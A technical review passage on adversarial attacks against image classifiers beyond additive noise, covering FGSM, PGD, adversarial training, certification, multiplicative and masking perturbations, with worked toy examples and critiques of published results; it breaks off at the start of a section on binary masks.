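# Adversarial changes to inputs beyond additive, norm-bounded noise

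## Additive attacks and the wider class of input changes

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. The best-known cases come from image classification. An image classifier takes a picture as a list of pixel values and outputs one label from a fixed list. The attacker slightly changes the pixel values of, for example, a picture of a panda. A person still sees a panda, but the classifier outputs some other animal, often with high confidence. Szegedy and colleagues described this weakness in neural networks in 2013.

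Any change that an attacker makes for this purpose is a perturbation. In most research, the attacker adds noise to the image, with a cap on the noise's size that is meant to keep the image looking the same. But an attacker can also multiply pixel values, delete or cover a region, alter brightness or colour, blur the image, or move its pixels. Some of these changes can be made without access to the image file. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that an optical film can produce blur and distortion, and that a printed patch can hide part of an object. Research on these other changes borrows most of its attacks, training methods and scores from the additive case, so that case comes first.

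### Adding noise within a budget

An additive norm-bounded attack limits the size of the noise, which researchers mostly measure with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the noise, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The limit is called the budget and written ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 8/255, a common choice for small colour photographs, lets every pixel change by up to about 3% of the full range. All the images within the budget make up the "norm ball" around the original.

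The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The attacker takes the model's loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right label, and computes its gradient g with respect to the image. For each pixel, g gives the direction that raises the loss and how steeply it does so. An L-infinity budget lets each pixel move by ε whatever the others do. If the loss were a straight-line function, the best move would therefore be to push every pixel the full distance in the direction of its sign:

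x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

An L2 budget is a single total for the whole image, so the attacker spends most of it on the steep pixels:

x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Suppose an image has three pixels, x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), and a classifier computes the score s = 2.1 − 2x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃. It labels the image "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Here s = 0.3, so the classifier correctly labels the image "cat". The loss is −s, and its gradient is (2, −1, 2).

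With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, FGSM adds (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The new image is (0.6, 0.3, 0.7), the score drops to −0.2 and the label becomes "dog". With an L2 budget of 0.15, the attacker divides the gradient by its length, 3, multiplies the result by 0.15 and adds the resulting vector, (0.1, −0.05, 0.1). The score drops to −0.15, and the label also becomes "dog".

In the L-infinity case, the score fell by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 2). Every pixel contributed, and a real photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues thought adversarial examples exist mainly because many changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the output. They fooled GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

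Neural networks are nonlinear, so one long step can overshoot, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. The attacker starts from a random point in the norm ball, computes the gradient there, and takes a small step. If the step leaves the ball, the attacker projects the image back to the nearest allowed point. After a few dozen rounds, the attacker may start again from another random point and keep the result with the highest loss.

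In the toy example, PGD starts at x itself for simplicity, with a step size of 0.06 and an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The first step gives (0.56, 0.34, 0.66). The second gives (0.62, 0.28, 0.72). Every pixel has now moved 0.12, so the projection clips the image to (0.6, 0.3, 0.7). FGSM gives the same image, as it must for a linear score. In a network, the gradient can change between steps. If the slope of the middle pixel had turned positive after the first step, PGD would have brought that pixel back up to 0.4, while FGSM would still have moved it to 0.3. Projection onto an L2 ball shrinks the whole noise pattern instead of clipping each pixel. For example, noise of (0.2, −0.1, 0.2) has length 0.3, so a budget of 0.15 halves it.

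### Training against the attack and scoring the result

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one objective:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the true label and δ for the noise. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current model on every batch of images, updates the parameters on the altered images, and repeats, a procedure called adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried it with FGSM, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that, with large budgets, networks trained on FGSM images learned to handle those images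 but had no resistance to PGD.

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered test inputs, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on test inputs that a stated attack has altered within a stated budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM but 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD, so a robust accuracy is close to meaningless unless the attack is named.

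Those are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. An attacker without that access can build adversarial examples on a different model and hope that they transfer to the target. Seven-step PGD reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 50.0% in the white-box setting and to 64.2% when the attacker used an independently trained copy. When that copy had only ordinary training, accuracy was 86.0%, so the attack had little effect.

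Scores have risen considerably since. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy at the same budget. It was trained with an extra 300 million synthetic images. Robust models are still less accurate on clean inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust CIFAR-10 models were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points behind ordinary models of the same architecture.

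Adversarial training needs labels, because its loss measures the distance from the right answer. Virtual adversarial training (VAT), from Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, replaces the right answer with the model's own current prediction:

penalty(x) = D[ p(y|x), p(y|x + r) ], where r is the noise of L2 length at most ε that makes D largest

D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Training minimises the ordinary loss on the labelled images plus α times the average penalty over all images, labelled or not. At r = 0 the two predictions are identical, so D is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, which gives an FGSM step no direction to follow. Miyato and colleagues instead use the power method, a standard iterative technique, to find the direction in which D curves upwards most. They keep the total computation within three times that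 of ordinary training. Their aim was better accuracy from few labels, not security, but the penalty does not require r to be added to the input, and the same method works with other kinds of change.

All the robust accuracies above come from attacks, which can miss adversarial inputs that exist, so the true figures may be lower. On the same RobustBench list, the second-ranked model scored 75.28% against the standard suite of attacks, and a further attack lowered that to 73.10%. Some earlier overestimates were far larger. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported.

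A certificate for an input is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the classifier's prediction on it. The three-pixel classifier is easy to certify. Its score is 0.3, and L-infinity noise of size ε can lower that by at most 5ε, so no attack with a budget below 0.06 can succeed. L2 noise of size ε can lower the score by at most 3ε, so the budget must be at least 0.1. Real networks are much harder to certify. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that exact verification is computationally hard, so practical methods prove looser bounds and can fail to certify an input that is in fact safe.

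### One formula for every kind of change

Nan and colleagues write the attacker's problem in a form that covers additive noise and everything else:

maximise L( c(f(x, e)), y ) over all e in Ω

Here c is the classifier, f is the function that changes the input, e holds the parameters that the attacker chooses, and Ω is the set of allowed parameters, which serves as the budget. Each choice of f defines a perturbation family. Each family has an identity value e₀, for which f(x, e₀) = x. The table applies five families to the three-pixel image, repeating the edge pixels where a formula needs pixels beyond the border.

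| Family | f(x, e) | Identity value | Example | New image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | x + e | all zeros | e = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.7) | −0.2 |
| Multiplication | x · e, pixel by pixel | all ones | e = (1.2, 0.75, 1.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.66) | −0.12 |
| Masking | x · (1 − m) + p · m | m all zeros | m = (0, 1, 0), p black | (0.5, 0, 0.6) | −0.1 |
| Blur | x convolved with a kernel e | 1 at the centre, 0 elsewhere | e = (¼, ½, ¼) | (0.475, 0.475, 0.55) | 0.525 |
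| Displacement | each pixel takes its value from a shifted position | all shifts zero | shift of half a pixel | (0.45, 0.5, 0.6) | 0.5 |

In the masking row, the mask m is an array that marks which pixels to replace, and p is their replacement content. If m is zero everywhere, p can be anything, so an identity value need not be unique. In the displacement row, a shift by a fraction of a pixel gives a weighted average of the neighbouring values.

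Only the first three changes switch the prediction from "cat" to "dog". Displacement, like blur with non-negative weights that add up to one, produces only averages of existing pixel values, so every pixel stays between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest score within that range is 2.1 − 1.2 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.1, which is still "cat". This certifies the image against both kinds of change, however strong, even though additive noise of 0.1 can change the prediction.

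PGD still works if the attacker computes the gradient with respect to e instead of the pixels, takes a step in e, and projects e back into Ω. The projection is often trivial, such as clipping a ratio to a range, but it is much harder if the attacker keeps the pixels as the variables and replaces the norm with some other distance. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, note that PGD depends on a projection formula and so handles only the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms (L1 is the sum of the absolute changes); for other distances they needed a general-purpose solver. The attacker also can't use gradients to choose the position and size of a square patch, because these are whole numbers, and has to search over them in some other way.

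Families of input changes also differ in how many numbers the attacker can choose. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the attacker chooses 3,072 numbers for additive noise, 2,048 for a displacement field, and 25 for a 5-by-5 blur kernel.

Text fits this scheme less easily because words are discrete, so an attacker cannot add a small value such as 0.03 to a word. The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) concludes that the image norms do not apply directly to text, which needs its own measures of similarity. Most work on non-additive changes concerns images and video, which this report covers from here on.

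### What a norm gets wrong

Norms are a poor proxy for human perception, both because subtle changes can have large norms and because obvious changes can have small ones. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in any of these norms. As an extreme example, if a 32-by-32 greyscale image of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, it still looks like a square of thin stripes, but every pixel has changed from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The L-infinity distance is therefore 1 and the L2 distance is 32, the largest possible for an image of that size, whereas a usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Ordinary images are smoother, so the distances are smaller, but *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) reports the same effect for a shifted handwritten digit.

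Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, simulated a slight turn of the camera and found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the representation that large models such as open-CLIP and DINO-v2 compute for about 40% of test images. Networks designed to be unaffected by cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other, still failed 11% of the time when the shift was realistic.

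Conversely, a change that is small in a norm can alter what the picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested an MNIST classifier that was certified to keep its correct output on 87% of test digits under any L-infinity change up to 0.4. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit, and 40 people then labelled the results. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. The classifier kept the original labels, as certified, and matched the human labels only 12% of the time. The certificate was valid, but it covered changes that turned one digit into another. Adversarial training had the same effect at a limit of 0.3. On altered digits that people read as a new digit, an ordinary network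 agreed with them 33% of the time and a PGD-trained one never did.

MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and a budget of 0.4 is more than ten times what researchers use on photographs. There is less evidence from photographs. Tramèr and colleagues show one image in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch and another in which harmless random noise changes the goldfinch image by the same L2 distance. That distance is 19, however, while Liang and colleagues attacked ImageNet photographs with 4.7. Tramèr and colleagues also take an example closer to practice from earlier work, in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 makes a cat look like a shower-curtain print. At the budgets now used for photographs, the stronger objection to the norm ball concerns the changes it excludes.

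Security is another reason to study input changes beyond additive, norm-bounded noise. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need to make an imperceptible change, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the video or film a television screen to evade automatic matching, and their viewers tolerate the visible changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of altering it imperceptibly.

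### Is every change an addition?

One objection to treating these families separately is that any altered image x′ equals x + (x′ − x), so the change is always additive noise. A model that resists all additive noise up to a large enough budget therefore also resists shifts, blurs and masks.

The identity is true, and Nan and colleagues accept it. But to include the shifted stripes, the L-infinity budget must be 1, and a ball of that radius contains every image, so a classifier that was robust on it would give them all the same label. Even at 0.5, as Mądry and colleagues remark, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey. The family of shifts is tiny by comparison. Shifts of at most one whole pixel in each direction give nine images, counting the original, and all nine show the same stripes.

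*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows four changes to a photograph of rose hips, each with an L-infinity size of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and stronger colour leave the fruit recognisable, but the fourth change turns it into something else. A limit on L-infinity size that allows the first three also allows the fourth, and a smaller limit excludes all four. Purification, which tries to recover the clean image before classification, has the same difficulty. If a method that assumes additive noise is allowed to make changes large enough to undo a heavy blur, it can also move the image into another class.

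Some researchers keep additive changes but alter the shape of the ball that bounds them. Muthukumar and colleagues treat a change as more dangerous the more it points towards training images of other classes. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) certifies robustness within an ellipsoid instead of an L2 ball. The ellipsoid is long in the directions in which neighbouring images in the data differ and short in the rest. Tramèr and colleagues proved a limit to this approach. A distance that always ranked images of the same class as closer than images of other classes would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

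A perturbation family avoids that problem by using something people already know, for instance that sliding a picture sideways does not change what it depicts. It still needs a budget, because a mask can grow until it covers an entire stop sign, and then the classifier has no correct answer to give.

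## Multiplying each pixel by a bounded ratio

Multiplicative changes are the family closest to additive noise. The attacker chooses one number for every pixel value, but multiplies by it instead of adding it. A natural limit is a ratio bound, r, the largest factor by which the attacker may multiply or divide any value. A ratio bound of 1.04 allows factors from 1/1.04, about 0.962, to 1.04. Factors of only 0 and 1 would form a binary mask, which deletes pixels, and factors that vary smoothly across the picture would look like uneven lighting. Here, each pixel value has its own factor, and a ratio bound close to 1 keeps every change small.

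Shao-Yuan Lo and Vishal Patel introduced the ratio bound in 2020 with Multiplicative Adversarial Videos (MultAV), an attack on networks that recognise the action in a short video clip.

### The multiplicative step

MultAV follows the routine of PGD with a different step. The attacker computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the whole clip. Where the gradient is positive, the attacker multiplies the pixel value by a factor α slightly above 1, and where it is negative, divides by α:

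x ← x · α^sign(g)

The attacker then clips each value to the range from x₀/r to r · x₀, where x₀ is the original value. Suppose α is 1.03, r is 1.04 and a pixel starts at 0.5. If its gradient is positive for two steps, the pixel rises to 0.515 and then 0.530, and clipping lowers it to 0.52. If the gradient turns negative after the first step, the second step returns the pixel to 0.5.

For positive pixel values, this is exactly L-infinity PGD on the logarithm of the clip. Let u = log x. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to u is x · g, which has the same sign as g because x is positive. Taking logarithms of the step and of the ratio bound gives:

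u ← u + log α · sign(x · g), with |u − u₀| ≤ log r

The step size is log α and the budget is log r, which is 0.0392 for a ratio bound of 1.04. Methods for additive noise, including certification, therefore apply if one treats the logarithms as the input and the exponential as the network's first layer. This does not work for black pixels, because zero has no logarithm. Engineers use the same change of variable to remove speckle, the grain in ultrasound images, which multiplies the signal. *SDDPM* (2023) explains that homomorphic filtering takes the logarithm of the image to make the noise additive.

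The equivalence depends on the sign function, which discards the size of the gradient. An L2 version can use g divided by its length as the exponent of α. However, the steepest L2 direction in log space is x · g divided by its own length, which puts more of the change on bright pixels.

### Noise in proportion to the signal

If the factor is 1 + e, then x · (1 + e) = x + x · e, so multiplication adds noise whose size depends on the pixel it lands on. Altinses and Schwung (2026), in *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning*, use this model for faults such as fluctuating sensor gain. With a ratio bound of 1.04 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the largest possible changes are:

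| Original value | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.0038 |
| 0.39 | 0.0156 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.0346 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0385 |

A black pixel cannot change, and a white one can only get darker. In a colour image the rule applies to each channel separately, so a pure red pixel has no green or blue for the attacker to scale up.

An additive budget of 4/255, or 0.0157, allows the same change to every pixel value. The ratio bound allows a larger increase than that for values above about 0.39 and a smaller one for values below it. Ignoring the limit at white, both budgets allow the same average increase in a frame whose average value is about 0.39, and the ratio bound allows more in brighter frames and less in darker ones.

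The three-pixel classifier from earlier, with x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) and the score 2.1 − 2x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃, has fairly bright pixels. The attacker lowers the score most by multiplying the first and third pixels by r and dividing the second by r. At r = 1.04 the score falls from 0.3 to 0.197, compared with 0.222 under additive noise of 4/255, and the label stays "cat" in both cases. The score reaches zero at r of about 1.117, so no attack with a smaller ratio bound can change the label, which is a certificate for this family.

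Brightness also affects how much a change to a pixel alters a network's output. Altinses and Schwung prove that, for a fully connected layer with random zero-mean weights, the expected squared change in the output is proportional to the sum of x²e² over the altered inputs. For equal e, a pixel of 0.9 thus contributes 81 times as much as one of 0.1. The same scaling holds in a convolutional layer, where the change reaches only the outputs whose window covers the pixel. An attacker who matches the sign of each change to the gradient takes the weights into account, so the effects on a linear score add up directly. If the weights are equal, the brighter pixel then contributes nine times as much as the darker one.

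The objection that every change is an addition is stronger here than it was for the shifted stripes. If the attacker keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, a ratio bound of 1.04 changes each one by at most 0.0385. All of these changes therefore fit inside an L-infinity ball of radius 10/255, which is only slightly larger than the usual 8/255.

### Training on multiplicative videos

Lo and Patel tested the attack on UCF101, which has 13,320 clips of 101 kinds of action. Their classifier was a 3D ResNet-18, whose filters extend across time as well as the frame. After ordinary training, its accuracy under the multiplicative L-infinity attack was 7.19%. Adversarial training raised that to 41.61% with additive noise and to 47.00% with the multiplicative attack.

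They argue that multiplicative noise challenges defences built for additive noise because it has a different distribution. The gap of 5.4 percentage points between multiplicative and additive training fits that argument, but the difference seems modest. Multiplicative training gained 39.8 points over ordinary training, and additive training alone gained 34.4 points, or 86% as much.

Part of the remaining gap may come from the difference in budgets. The additive model was trained against changes of at most 4/255, while the multiplicative attack at a ratio of 1.04 could change bright values by up to 9.8/255. A fairer comparison would use a model trained with an additive budget of 10/255, which covers every change that the ratio bound permits. If that model also fell short of 47%, the shape of the noise would explain the gap better than its size.

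The experiment also tested only multiplicative attacks, so its results don't show whether the multiplicatively trained model resists additive ones. There is reason to doubt that it does, because an additive attacker could put noise in dark areas, which multiplicative training barely changes. During that training, a pixel with value 0.1 changes by at most 0.004, about a quarter of what an additive budget of 4/255 allows, and a black pixel doesn't change at all.

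Lo and Patel also do not give the clean accuracy of the two adversarially trained models, and a model that is more accurate on unaltered clips can score higher under attack for that reason alone. A companion study, *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (Lo and Patel, 2020), indicates how much adversarial training can lower clean accuracy. It used a larger network, 3D ResNeXt-101, on UCF101 clips of 40 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels. Additive training at 4/255 raised the network's accuracy under PGD from 3.3% to 49.0% and lowered its clean accuracy from 89.0% to 78.6%. A difference of a few points in clean accuracy between the two ResNet-18 models would be small compared with that 10.4-point loss, but it could account for much of a 5.4-point gap.

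MultAV also comes in an L2 version and in three versions that multiply only part of each frame: a rectangle, a border or scattered single pixels. The companion study used additive forms of these three attacks, with a 30-by-30 rectangle (7% of the frame), a border 10 pixels wide (33%) and 100 random pixels (under 1%), and let the chosen pixels take any value. Multiplication is more restrictive, since a black pixel stays black whatever the ratio. A tinted film, which scales the light that passes through it, is a closer physical match than a sticker, which can be bright even on a dark coat.

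### One transformation for every image

MultAV finds new factors for each clip. A universal attack uses one fixed change for all images, so the attacker does the optimisation once and needs no gradient afterwards. Zamichos, Mygdalis and Pitas, in *Properties of Learning Multiplicative Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Data*, write this change as:

x′ = Tx + b

Here x is the image as a list of D values, T is a D-by-D matrix and b is a noise pattern. Standard universal attacks fix T as the identity matrix and learn b. The formula allows an attacker to learn the multiplicative part T and the additive part b together, but in the experiments b is zero and the attacker learns only T. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) optimises an additive pattern jointly with another change, but that change moves pixels instead of scaling them.

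If T is diagonal, each pixel has its own factor, as in MultAV. A full T can also mix pixels, so it can blur or shift the image. Neither version bounds the ratio. Instead, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of the classifier's loss for a chosen wrong label and a penalty for structural difference from the original image.

Zamichos and colleagues compared both versions with two additive universal attacks, UAP and SGD-UAP, on MNIST digits and two sets of photographs. They tuned the attacks to reduce the classifier to similar accuracies, then compared image quality. Each attack's cell in the table gives the classifier's accuracy, then the structural similarity (SSIM) between altered and original images, which is 1 for identical images.

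| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Diagonal T | Full T | UAP | SGD-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.7% | 9.1%, 0.81 | 5.9%, 0.83 | 12.5%, 0.25 | 11.4%, 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 15.0%, 0.86 | 15.8%, 0.81 | 17.6%, 0.31 | 14.9%, 0.21 |
| STL-10 | 77.6% | 21.2%, 0.77 | 19.9%, 0.62 | 22.0%, 0.09 | 21.8%, 0.20 |

Images altered by the multiplicative attacks keep far more of their structure, but Zamichos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the similarity penalty, which the additive attacks lack. On MNIST, the additive SGD-UAP had the lowest mean squared error, at 0.021, followed by the full matrix at 0.032 and the diagonal matrix at 0.100. The diagonal matrix's poor result is to be expected on digits with a black background, because it can alter only the strokes, while a full matrix can copy brightness from the strokes into the background.

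Zamichos and colleagues suggest using the method to protect privacy. Someone could alter photographs to defeat automatic recognition and later reverse the change, while an outsider would struggle to work out T. With a full matrix on MNIST, an outsider needed nearly 784 pairs of original and altered images, one per pixel, to restore the classifier's accuracy. The diagonal version lacks this protection. Dividing one altered image by its original gives the factor at every pixel that is not black, so a few pairs would be enough to find all the factors, just as one subtraction reveals additive noise.

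### Speckle in ultrasound images

Ultrasound is a natural target because its ordinary noise, called speckle, is multiplicative. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, attacked a network that outlines thyroid nodules. Their attacker could see only the network's output and had 500 queries per clip. The attack generates random noise with roughly the statistics of speckle, smooths it, concentrates it near the network's predicted outline, and multiplies it into the image. It varies the noise's position, spread and strength, keeping the strength between 0.03 and 0.20.

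The score was the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions and equals 1 for a perfect match. On 31 test nodules, the attack lowered it from 0.76 to 0.47 on average, although the altered images had a structural similarity of 0.94 to the originals. Applying a blur and then a median filter raised the score on attacked images to 0.57 and barely lowered the score on clean ones. The attacker did not know about this filtering and might otherwise have found noise that survives it.

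The average L-infinity distance was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, much larger than a ratio bound of 1.04 allows. Dietrich and McShannon compared the speckle attack with one that alters the image's frequencies, which lowered the score only to 0.65. They did not compare it with additive noise of the same size in the same places, so placing the noise along the outline may have contributed as much to the drop as making it multiplicative.

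### Noise that shrinks as the signal grows

The reverse dependence is also possible. *T-MLA* (Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues, 2025) attacks neural image compression, in which one network turns a picture into a short code and another reconstructs the picture from it. The attacker wants an image that looks unchanged but comes out badly damaged after compression.

The attack first applies a wavelet transform, which splits the image into a coarse version and several layers of detail. Adding noise to the wavelet coefficients would gain nothing new, because the transform is linear and the result would still be additive noise on the pixels. The attack instead changes each coefficient w by a log-exponential formula:

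w′ = sign(w) · log( exp(|w|) + n )

The attacker chooses n, and n = 0 leaves the coefficient unchanged. For small n, the magnitude changes by about n · exp(−|w|). With n = 0.03, a coefficient of 0.01 grows by 0.029, a coefficient of 1 by 0.011 and a coefficient of 2 by 0.004. This formula adds noise to the exponential of a value, while MultAV adds it to the logarithm, so the change here shrinks as the value grows instead of growing with it. Large coefficients usually represent edges, where the researchers expect people to notice a change, so the formula alters edges less than weak detail.

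The budget for n also depends on the scale, with 0.03 for the coarsest layer of detail and 0.097 for the finest. The attacker uses gradients to steer the image towards two targets, one for how closely the altered image matches the original and one for how poor the reconstruction should be. Both targets are peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR), which are higher for closer matches and fall by 10 decibels when the mean squared error grows tenfold.

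The results below are averages over three image collections, for three compression networks.

| Network | Altered input, PGD | Altered input, T-MLA | Reconstruction, PGD | Reconstruction, T-MLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020-Anchor | 40.2 dB | 55.8 dB | 8.9 dB | 25.0 dB |
| Cheng2020-Attention | 30.7 dB | 49.1 dB | 6.4 dB | 25.2 dB |
| LIC-TCM | 34.4 dB | 54.3 dB | 11.0 dB | 25.7 dB |

T-MLA changes the input far less than PGD does, but it also does far less damage to the reconstruction. Kalmykov and colleagues describe the attack success as comparable, which these figures do not support. A better-matched comparison, on one network and one collection, uses APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. APGD brought the reconstruction down to 25.2 dB, about the same as T-MLA, but its input was at 42.1 dB, nearly 14 dB below T-MLA's. This is a large advantage for T-MLA, although T-MLA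 has an explicit target for the input's quality and APGD does not.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the log-exponential formula. When the researchers applied the formula directly to pixels, the input for Cheng2020-Anchor reached only 43.4 dB, so the wavelets matter a lot. Testing additive noise on wavelet coefficients with the same two targets would isolate the formula's effect, but the main comparison does not include this test.

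Saving an adversarial image as an 8-bit file could also destroy part of the attack, because it rounds every value to a whole step. An input at 55.8 dB differs from the original by a root-mean-square error of about 0.4 steps. The published algorithm does not model this rounding.

### Scaling the weights instead of the input

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so multiplying an input by a factor has the same effect on that neuron as multiplying its weight by that factor. In the three-pixel classifier, the factors (1.2, 0.75, 1.1) lowered the score to −0.12. Keeping the original image and changing the weights from (−2, 1, −2) to (−2.4, 0.75, −2.2) gives the same score.

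Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, extend this identity to additive changes. Adding noise n to a nonzero input x is equivalent to multiplying its weight by 1 + n/x. They conclude that a trainer can imitate many kinds of image corruption by perturbing the weights, without choosing which ones. Their method, DAMP, splits each training batch into parts. For each part, it multiplies all the network's weights by a new set of random factors centred on 1, and it then averages the resulting gradients. It takes about as long as ordinary training.

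The identity motivates DAMP but does not describe it exactly. Scaling one pixel is equivalent to scaling every weight applied to that pixel by the same factor, while DAMP draws a separate factor for each weight. A convolutional layer also applies each weight at many positions, so changing a weight cannot reproduce a change to a single pixel. Trinh and colleagues derive an upper bound on the loss under corruption, assuming a simple feedforward network.

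DAMP's factors are random. An adversarial version would choose the factors that raise the loss most, and Trinh and colleagues show that an existing method, adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), approximately does this. ASAM takes twice as long as DAMP for each pass through the data. The table gives accuracies on ImageNet photographs, on ImageNet-C (similar photographs with blur, noise, weather effects and other corruptions) and under FGSM with a budget of 2/224. ViT-S/16 is a vision transformer, and dropout is a common training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The three ResNet50 models were all trained for the same number of passes, and the three transformers for the same time.

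| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Dropout | 76.4% | 38.3% | 9.3% |
| ResNet50 | DAMP | 76.2% | 41.4% | 11.7% |
| ResNet50 | ASAM | 77.2% | 41.1% | 10.3% |
| ViT-S/16 | Dropout | 71.3% | 33.1% | 9.1% |
| ViT-S/16 | DAMP | 76.3% | 44.4% | 15.7% |
| ViT-S/16 | ASAM | 76.0% | 44.9% | 14.2% |

On ResNet50, DAMP gained 3.1 points on corrupted images and lost 0.2 on clean ones. The transformer improved much more on both, but it was trained with only basic image augmentation. When Trinh and colleagues added two stronger augmentation methods, DAMP's advantage over dropout shrank to 0.2 points on clean images and 1.5 on ImageNet-C. Random additive noise on the weights did only slightly better than ordinary training, so multiplication itself seems to matter. On CIFAR-100, training directly on a known corruption, zoom blur, gave better average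 corruption robustness than DAMP, but clean accuracy was lower.

None of these models withstands an attacker. Even the best of them misclassified 84% of images under FGSM alone.

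## Learned masks that delete parts of the input

If each factor can only be 0 or 1, multiplication deletes pixels instead of rescaling them. No ratio bound allows a factor of 0, so the attacker needs another limit, such as a cap on the number of deleted pixels. Yang and Ji (2019), in *Learning with Multiplicative Perturbations*, used such masks to train image classifiers. Their two methods, xAT and xVAT, are multiplicative versions of adversarial training with labels and of VAT, which needs no labels.

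### The objective for the mask

The altered image is x ⊙ z, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and the mask z has a 1 for each pixel to keep and a 0 for each pixel to delete. The mask should maximise:

D[ p(y|x), p(y|x ⊙ z) ] + λ · (number of pixels kept)

In xVAT, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's predictions on the original and the masked image. In xAT, D is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, as in additive adversarial training.

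Without the second term, which rewards kept pixels, the mask could delete the whole image. That would probably change the prediction a great deal, but the classifier would learn nothing from training on blank images. The second term is zero for an all-zero mask and largest for an all-one mask, but an all-one mask leaves the prediction unchanged, so the divergence is zero. The best mask usually lies between these extremes.

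The three-pixel classifier provides an example. Its image is (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) and its score is 2.1 − 2x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ = 0.3. The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) converts this score to a 57% probability of "cat". Let λ be 0.1. Keeping all three pixels gives a total of 0 + 0.3 = 0.30. Deleting all three raises the score to 2.1 and the probability to 89%, for a total of 0.33. The best of the eight masks is (0, 1, 0), which keeps only the second pixel and gives a score of 2.5, a probability of 92% and a total of 0.46 + 0.1 = 0.56.

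That mask makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. The divergence measures any change in the prediction, and xVAT has no label with which to identify mistakes. xAT, which uses the label, would pick (1, 0, 1). This mask deletes the only pixel that counts in favour of "cat" and lowers the score to −0.1, so the prediction becomes "dog".

The best mask depends heavily on λ. With λ = 1, deleting a pixel improves the objective only if it raises the divergence by more than 1, and in the toy example the best mask keeps everything. Yang and Ji used λ = 1 in all their experiments. Under the objective as written, deleting half of a 1,024-pixel image would have to raise the divergence by more than 512, but cutting the probability of a near-certain class to one in a million raises it by only about 14. Yang and Ji nevertheless describe masks that block the salient regions of an image. Their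 code may average the penalty over the pixels, or training may stop well short of the maximum.

### From binary masks to gradients

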